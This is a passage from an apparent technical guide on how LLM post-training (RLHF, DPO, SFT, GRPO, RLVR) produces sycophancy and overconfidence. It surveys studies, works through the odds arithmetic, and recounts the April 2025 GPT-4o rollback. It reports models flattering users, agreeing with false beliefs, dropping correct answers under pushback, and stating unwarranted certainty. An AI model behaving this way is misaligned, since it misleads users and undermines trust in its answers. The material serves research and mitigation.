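Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by response length. If the constant is 1,000, each wrong token gets a penalty of 0.001 whether the answer is short or long. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions that nearly all or almost none of the responses got right. The experiment changed both divisions together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the length correction.

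Developers cannot tell from an algorithm's name whether their code has this problem. The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the correction when responses get longer while accuracy stays flat. Developers can make this check more specific by recording the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If only wrong answers are growing, the normalisation is a likely cause. If right answers are growing too and accuracy is rising, the extra tokens may be useful reasoning, which a length penalty could remove.

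## Checking for sycophancy

RLHF makes a model more sycophantic if raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy then learns to agree more often. Researchers have measured each of these steps, with mixed results. Some sycophancy exists before RLHF, so a developer who finds it in a finished model can't assume that preference training caused it.

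### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who states one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agrees with the user. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

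The 95% figure exaggerates the preference for agreement because the bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, although the agreeing replies were still selected this way.

Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from believing a persuasive argument for something false rather than from enjoying agreement.

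Ordinary preference data favours agreement only weakly. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, for 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used the labels to predict which response raters chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

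Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three datasets by how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
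| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of this preference is justified, because users are often right. The results that matter are those for false or unsupported claims, and they differ between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. The Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

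Policy training can greatly amplify a weak preference, as in the earlier example of a 60% majority. Excluding ties, the preferred response in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If the reward model learned this as a general bonus for agreement, the best policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35.

### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the formula for the best policy. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so we convert their results. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with it (A = 1) and those that correct it (A = 0). Then average the exponentiated reward within each group:

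$$m_a=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\;\Big|\;A(x,y)=a\Big]$$

If the starting model agrees with probability p, the best policy agrees with probability p*, where

$$\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, and β = 0.5. The ratio of m₁ to m₀ is e² ≈ 7.4, so the odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 3.2, and the policy agrees 76% of the time. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every agreeing answer makes m₁ and m₀ equal, which restores the original 30%. Without this correction, a starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%, so a model that rarely endorses the false belief before training is less exposed to the reward's bias.

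In general, the penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree with users no more often than the starting model does, their method gives the one with the smallest KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution.

The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. In the ideal case of unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create this gap.

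Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correcting answers. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so poor that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average reward of agreeing answers is 0.09 lower because the poor ones have much lower rewards. Very weak optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. With β = 0.5, however, the exponential gives the better agreeing answers nearly all the weight, and agreement rises from 30% to 46%. A developer who checks only average rewards could wrongly predict that agreement will fall.

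Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased towards agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena users vote on their own conversations, and the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in that dataset fits this conjecture. But the three datasets differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test it.

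### What happened in tests

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or objects to the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The larger reward models were no better than the smaller ones.

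Some of this gap may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could also have made the answers more assertive or encouraging. At least one prompt, about the model's favourite colour, also has no right answer, so agreeing with the user there is hardly an error.

The team then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some relationship was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses, but the result shows that a gap measured on one model's responses can predict how selection will affect another's. The second model's PPO-trained version was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

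Results for Claude 2 were mixed too. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to choose among up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen answers agreed with users' mistaken beliefs less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model began to give more flattering feedback on arguments that users said they liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on the form of sycophancy as well as on the reward model.

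Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unclear whether a penalty would also preserve the other benefits of RLHF. A penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. It also requires knowing which user beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to dispute true statements.

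Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared value. This limits agreement on average but not on every prompt. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 would be right for a reward gap of 1, but with a gap of 2, agreement would still rise from 30% to 76%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts.

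The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had at first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a thread on its community forum.

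A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing answers half a point lower than correcting ones, while user feedback scores them one point higher. With a weight of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on user feedback, agreeing answers score 0.05 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they score 0.1 higher. If β = 0.1, the first mixture multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 0.6 and the second by about 2.7.

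OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. These are close to the signal that training had just begun to reward, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

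OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before launch. It had already announced changes to training and system prompts in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

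The episode fits the theory that rewarding user approval increases agreement, but it is weak evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time.

### Sycophancy before preference training

SFT can also increase agreement with users. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared PaLM, a family of Google base models, with versions fine-tuned on tasks written as instructions. The models answered questions about politics, philosophy and language research after a user had stated an opinion. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. The researchers suggest that the training data did not teach the model to distinguish an opinion from an instruction.

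The fine-tuned models also tended to agree with obvious errors when the user claimed to believe them. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time.

Evidence about base models is less consistent. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with users' opinions. Later papers describe the 2022 findings on RLHF differently. Wei and colleagues write that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues write that it neither added to the behaviour nor removed it (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They also cite a repeat of one of the 2022 tests that found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

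Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's original preference. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the two separately on multiple-choice questions:

$$\text{gap}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer}),\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the answer the user will suggest 20%, a gap of 1.1 in log-probability. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. If the user's suggestion narrows the gap by 1.5 in both models, it changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's.

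The team tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim stated in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-training changed the size of these shifts but not which sources caused larger ones. The base models largely lacked the second kind of sycophancy, which is giving up an answer after the user objects in a later message. Every post-trained checkpoint did this more often than its base, even when the two started out equally certain. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones.

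This division may not hold for every model. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Genadi and colleagues, in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a simple challenge. The results could conflict partly because researchers present conversations differently to base models, which have never been trained to take part in them.

### How DPO transfers sycophancy from other models

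Preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic even if none of them contains a sycophantic answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* follows Olmo 3 7B through post-training. The test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answers correctly, followed by 11 objections from the user. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed stable through the final reinforcement learning stage.

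Most of the increase came from the pairs written by two Qwen3 models. On the same test, the large model, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, which wrote the rejected responses. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, lowered the rate to 0.6%. This shows how strongly the choice of models affects the result, but reversing the labels is not a practical remedy because it would also train the model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

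The researchers then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio of the sycophancy rates in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This may partly reflect size or general ability, since the larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

Searching the data for bad examples would not have helped. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with several turns. The user made a factual correction in just 11 of these, and none of the corrections led to sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method made little difference. Six related preference methods, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected responses mattered most.

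DPO does not always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3 8B, sycophancy fell slightly between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. When the researchers replaced the responses in its preference data with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

### Are comparisons the problem?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that comparisons inevitably teach sycophancy, and that collecting more of them would not help. In Cheng's view, asking which answer is better compresses many considerations into one choice, which leaves agreement with the user as an easy substitute for quality. Cheng recommends that developers instead collect judgments about what is wrong with an answer, at least for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, because such errors are easier to verify.

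This argument is partly right. The bias remains even when Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so more data from equally biased raters will not remove it. The stronger claim conflicts with the experiments. A comparison can favour an answer that corrects the user as easily as one that agrees. Public reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and using them to select answers reduced sycophancy on those prompts. DPO also slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3.

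Cheng's paper contains no new experiments, and one of its supporting examples is doubtful. It cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly with written principles, was less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. In that study, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged, and GPT-4 was the model least affected by a user's suggested answer.

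Negative feedback can carry the same bias. A user may click thumbs-down because a correct answer contradicted them, and the signal added to GPT-4o included such clicks. Written criteria can also reward sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

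The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B against 20 such rubrics and 20 that favoured the opposite values. The models trained for the stated values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite values. The effect is small even though the team had selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

### Reducing sycophancy without making the model stubborn

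Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with SFT examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. They turned labelled data from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the training response always gave the right answer. They mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps.

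The resulting models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10% less often. All but the smallest also rejected almost all false sums, whatever the user believed. The smallest model began to accept all of them.

The method worked only if the researchers first removed claims that the model misjudged even when the prompt contained no opinion. On such claims, the correct answers seem to agree with the user at random, so the model learns to guess. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. In these examples, users state their view before the model answers, but the results of Yao and colleagues suggest that objections later in a conversation need their own training examples and tests.

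Developers can build preference pairs from the same claims, always marking the correct answer as chosen, whichever side the user takes. If the pairs come from two different models, developers should measure the sycophancy of both before training, because reading the pairs may not reveal it. For human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a more representative group of raters and checking the balance of preferences separately for true and false claims. They did not train a model on data rebalanced in this way.

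Changing the reward model's prompt takes less work. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement, to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-N selection then gave less sycophantic answers than it did with the unmodified reward model. They tested this only on selection, so the result doesn't show how well the change would work when training a policy.

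Every remedy for sycophancy also needs a test for stubbornness, because a model that never changes its answers would score perfectly on a test in which the user is always wrong. Developers can ask each question with no stated opinion, with a wrong one and with a right one, and then object to both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, after objections, abandons 8 of those answers but corrects 12 of its 20 errors. It now has 84 right answers, so changing its answers did more good than harm. A test of only the 80 correct answers would show a 10% sycophancy rate but not the improvement.

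The test should also include any information about the user that the finished product will give the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before messages written for that person. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The models' weights were the same with and without the profile, so developers should repeat the test without the profile before they look for a fault in training.

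## Checking whether a model's confidence can be trusted

An application can use a model's confidence to decide when to show an answer, when to look something up and when to ask a person. This works only if wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones. Post-training usually makes models overconfident, but the size of the effect depends on the training data, the chat formatting and how researchers measure confidence.

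Developers rarely publish these measurements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. The earlier GPT-4 report did include them. Anyone who wants to rely on a released model's confidence therefore has to measure its calibration themselves.

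### Two kinds of confidence and two kinds of error

Token probabilities exist for every answer, but users usually don't see them. Stated confidence, such as "I'm 80% sure", is part of the generated text, and the model may give the token "80" a probability of 0.99. Researchers also show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on another, so a calibration result applies only to the kind of confidence tested.

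AUROC measures whether confidence helps to find the errors, which ECE does not show. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

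Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Second model | 99% | 95% | 0.28 | 1 | 0.27 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is the same for every answer. The second is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would separate all its right answers from all its wrong ones. A developer could correct the second model's confidence levels without retraining, by measuring how often answers at each level are right and using those figures instead. This correction would not help the first model.

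### How preference training sharpens a 70% answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. Suppose also that the more probable answer is right for 70% of questions like this one, so the reference model is well calibrated.

SFT on answers in the same ratio keeps the probability of A at 0.7.

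In RLHF, a well-fitted reward model scores A higher by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The formula for the best policy then gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\Big)=\Big(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\Big)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the odds of A are 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.845. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 11,000 to 1, a probability of 0.9999. DPO has the same ideal optimum. The raters only confirmed what the reference model already represented, but training multiplies their preference into the existing odds. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the confidence at β = 0.1 is 30 points too high.

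RLVR sharpens the answer too, even if the checker never makes a mistake. If the policy gives A with probability q, its average reward is

$$0.7\,q+0.3\,(1-q)=0.3+0.4\,q$$

which is highest when q = 1. Always choosing A raises the share of right answers from 58% to 70%, so the policy gains accuracy from the same change that ruins the calibration of its token probabilities.

Sharpening can preserve the ranking. If the reference model and the raters both favoured the first answer to another question 90% of the time, its probability would also move close to 1 but stay above 0.9999. This would worsen ECE but not AUROC. In this idealised case, dividing the log-odds by 1 + 1/β would recover the original probabilities exactly. Temperature scaling, a common repair, similarly divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out questions. Real training does not sharpen every answer by the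 same rule, so one constant cannot undo all the sharpening.

### The three methods on the same tasks

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on 35,000 examples. The examples covered the seven tasks in the test, from multiple-choice questions to school maths and trivia. For multiple choice, confidence was the probability of the chosen option as a share of all the options. For maths and trivia, it was the probability of "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct. The averages were as follows:

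| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best on both measures. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO "degraded" the reliability of confidence, but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC, and ECE improved under every method. They say ECE improved under GRPO and DPO because accuracy rose while confidence stayed at the same excessive level, which narrowed the gap between the two. That explanation fits GRPO, whose ECE fell by 0.028 as accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Under DPO, ECE fell by 0.046 while accuracy rose by 3.1 points, so accuracy probably explains only part of the change.

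The drop in DPO's AUROC came almost entirely from the maths questions, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. Only 6% of the DPO model's maths answers were wrong, so the maths figure depends on relatively few errors.

The preference pairs were also artificial. For multiple-choice questions, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong option, and for maths and trivia answers it was an empty string. Training a model to prefer any answer to an empty string teaches it to write something, but not which answers are likely to be wrong. DPO with realistic wrong answers might have done better or worse.

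The experiment shows that SFT can correct a model's overconfidence. It cannot show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. When that model's answers to yes-or-no reading questions were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, the average confidence in nine of them rounded to 1.000, although accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

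After GRPO, the model's judgments of its own trivia answers were close to all-or-nothing. In the five groups with the lowest confidence, 14% to 44% of the answers were right, but the average probability of "Yes" was never above 0.011. In the next group, 67% were right and the probability was 0.959. The reward encouraged this because the model earned 1 for judging its answer correctly and 0 otherwise. Its best policy was therefore to put all the probability on "Yes" when the answer was more likely right than wrong, and on "No" otherwise. After SFT, the probability of "Yes" rose gradually across the ten groups, from 0.12 where 5% of answers were right to 0.94 where 98% were.

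Confidence that varies gradually is more useful in an application. Xie and colleagues built a system that retrieved documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to only 31%, so the developer had little control over how often the system retrieved documents. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. Retrieving for 58% of questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving for all of them.

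For maths and trivia, the SFT examples were correct answers that the model had generated itself. Training on these solutions raised maths accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original maths solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

### Confident errors on rare facts

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a less favourable effect of SFT. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each made 38 to 104 confident errors. The tuned models each made 560 to 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. Two annotators read 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong.

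These factors exaggerate the loss of reliability, because the tuned models also gave many more confident right answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. That is still a serious failure, because answers given with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested each checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. The last column is calculated from the other two:

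| Checkpoint | Confident and right (all questions) | Confident and wrong (all questions) | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Every stage added confident errors, so no single stage is responsible for the final model's overconfidence. SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, but DPO added the most. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by about four points during SFT, about four during DPO and two during RLVR.

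Tülu 3 is a good test case because its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. In a second series of checkpoints, from Mistral 7B to the DPO-trained Zephyr, the average length of wrong answers rose from 3 tokens to 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO. Length distorts a confidence score averaged over tokens. If a model gives the decisive word a probability of 0.5 and every other token a probability of 1, a three-token answer scores 0.79 and a 40-token answer scores 0.98. Ordinary variation in phrasing can instead lower the score of a full sentence. Confident errors in this series fell from 0.84% to 0.06% after SFT, then rose to 2.99% after DPO, but these numbers may partly reflect the change in length.

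Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to catch confident errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten samples per question with moderate randomness, a tuned Mistral model repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

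### How much comes from the chat format

Instruction-tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Base models do not, so a comparison between the two may partly measure the template. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave tuned models the questions without it and counted the confident errors:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the rise that remained |
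|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The researchers conclude that the trained weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their results do not support this, since about half the rise or more disappeared without the template. Base models also received two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a name, whereas the tuned models without the template received only the question. The comparison therefore cannot precisely separate the effect of the weights from that of the template.

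The paper's counts are inconsistent too. The tuned Qwen3 8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 here, supposedly on the same questions. One table shows that tuning lowered accuracy, while another shows that it raised accuracy. Every version of the counts shows a large increase in confident errors, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six pairs of base and tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, using the same plain prompt for both, then added the chat template for the tuned models. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the template, so about five-sixths of the rise came from the changed weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, however,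 tuning and the template each contributed about half.

These results need not conflict. ECE covers answers at every level of confidence, while Huang and colleagues counted only errors above 0.95, and a template that raises confidence slightly can move many answers over that threshold. A developer should test with the formatting the finished product will use, then repeat the test without it to see how much the formatting affects the result.

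Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options. With the template, the tuned models had an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71, compared with 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models. These figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong, so a model that always stated 95% would have an ECE of 0.70. In ordinary use, the model would state a percentage only for the answer it chose. Tian and colleagues (2023) had found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so neither measure is always more reliable.

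### Why SFT helped in one experiment and harmed in the other

Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B cut expected calibration error by four-fifths, while supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3 quadrupled confident errors. Both runs used the same loss, but the two datasets contained different information about the model's accuracy.

Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks. Their training data also included the model's own right and wrong answers, each with the correct verdict. SFT matches the frequencies in its data, and here those frequencies reflected the model's successes and errors.

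The SFT data for Tülu 3 consisted of about 940,000 general instructions and responses. From these the model learned how an assistant replies, but not how often its own answers about, say, an obscure film director are right. A typical demonstration gives one answer without hesitation, because its author knew the answer or had looked it up. A model that copies this directness on facts it never learned will be overconfident, much as training on unfamiliar facts can lead it to invent answers. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, Zhu and colleagues (2023) named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration.

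The starting points also differed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already overconfident, so matching realistic frequencies lowered its confidence. The base model for Tülu 3 gave few confident answers, and most of those were right, so its calibration had more room to get worse.

This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it by varying only the data. If it is correct, calibration learned on one set of tasks should transfer imperfectly to others, as happened in one of the repair experiments described below.

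### Reward models that favour confident wording

RLHF can also raise a model's stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024), as described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models used for PPO often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. The policy then learns to state high confidence.

Suppose a model says it is "certain" in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and "unsure" in the rest. If the reward model adds 0.2 points for "certain" in every case, the best policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that word by e² ≈ 7.4. The model now says "certain" in 97% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, and AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.57. When a model has only a few ways to express confidence, a uniform bonus can therefore damage the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the average confidence.

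Before training a policy, a developer can check whether the reward model favours confident wording by taking a few hundred right and wrong answers, writing a confident and a hesitant version of each, and comparing the scores. A good reward model should score the confident version higher when the answer is right and the hesitant version higher when it is wrong. If it scores the confident version higher in both cases, the policy will probably learn to sound certain.

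A reward for correctness alone does not discourage overconfidence either. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks use the same scoring, so they also reward guessing.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with RLVR answered 61.7% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.38, the same as its error rate, as they would be if it always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC of 0.51 was close to chance.

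### Repairing the confidence

Some ways to correct a model's confidence need no retraining. One is temperature scaling, which requires access to the model's scores and a set of questions with known answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) explores better ways to calibrate trained models. All of its test models were notably overconfident, including one trained with RLHF and the others with DPO. Another option is to change who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message before asking for confidence lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked.

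Reinforcement learning can include stated confidence in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c = p, and it then equals p². Stating an honest probability is therefore the best policy, and the model still earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA, this reward lowered ECE from 0.38 under plain RLVR to 0.09, with almost the same accuracy. The ranking improved much less, to an AUROC of 0.58. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have scored by stating 61% every time, so most of the gain came from a lower average confidence.

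Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why such a reward may teach so little. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values that the model samples, and the three models they examined stated less than 50% in under 5% of their responses. The researchers therefore added an SFT stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response the confidence target

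$$c^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,q+\tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

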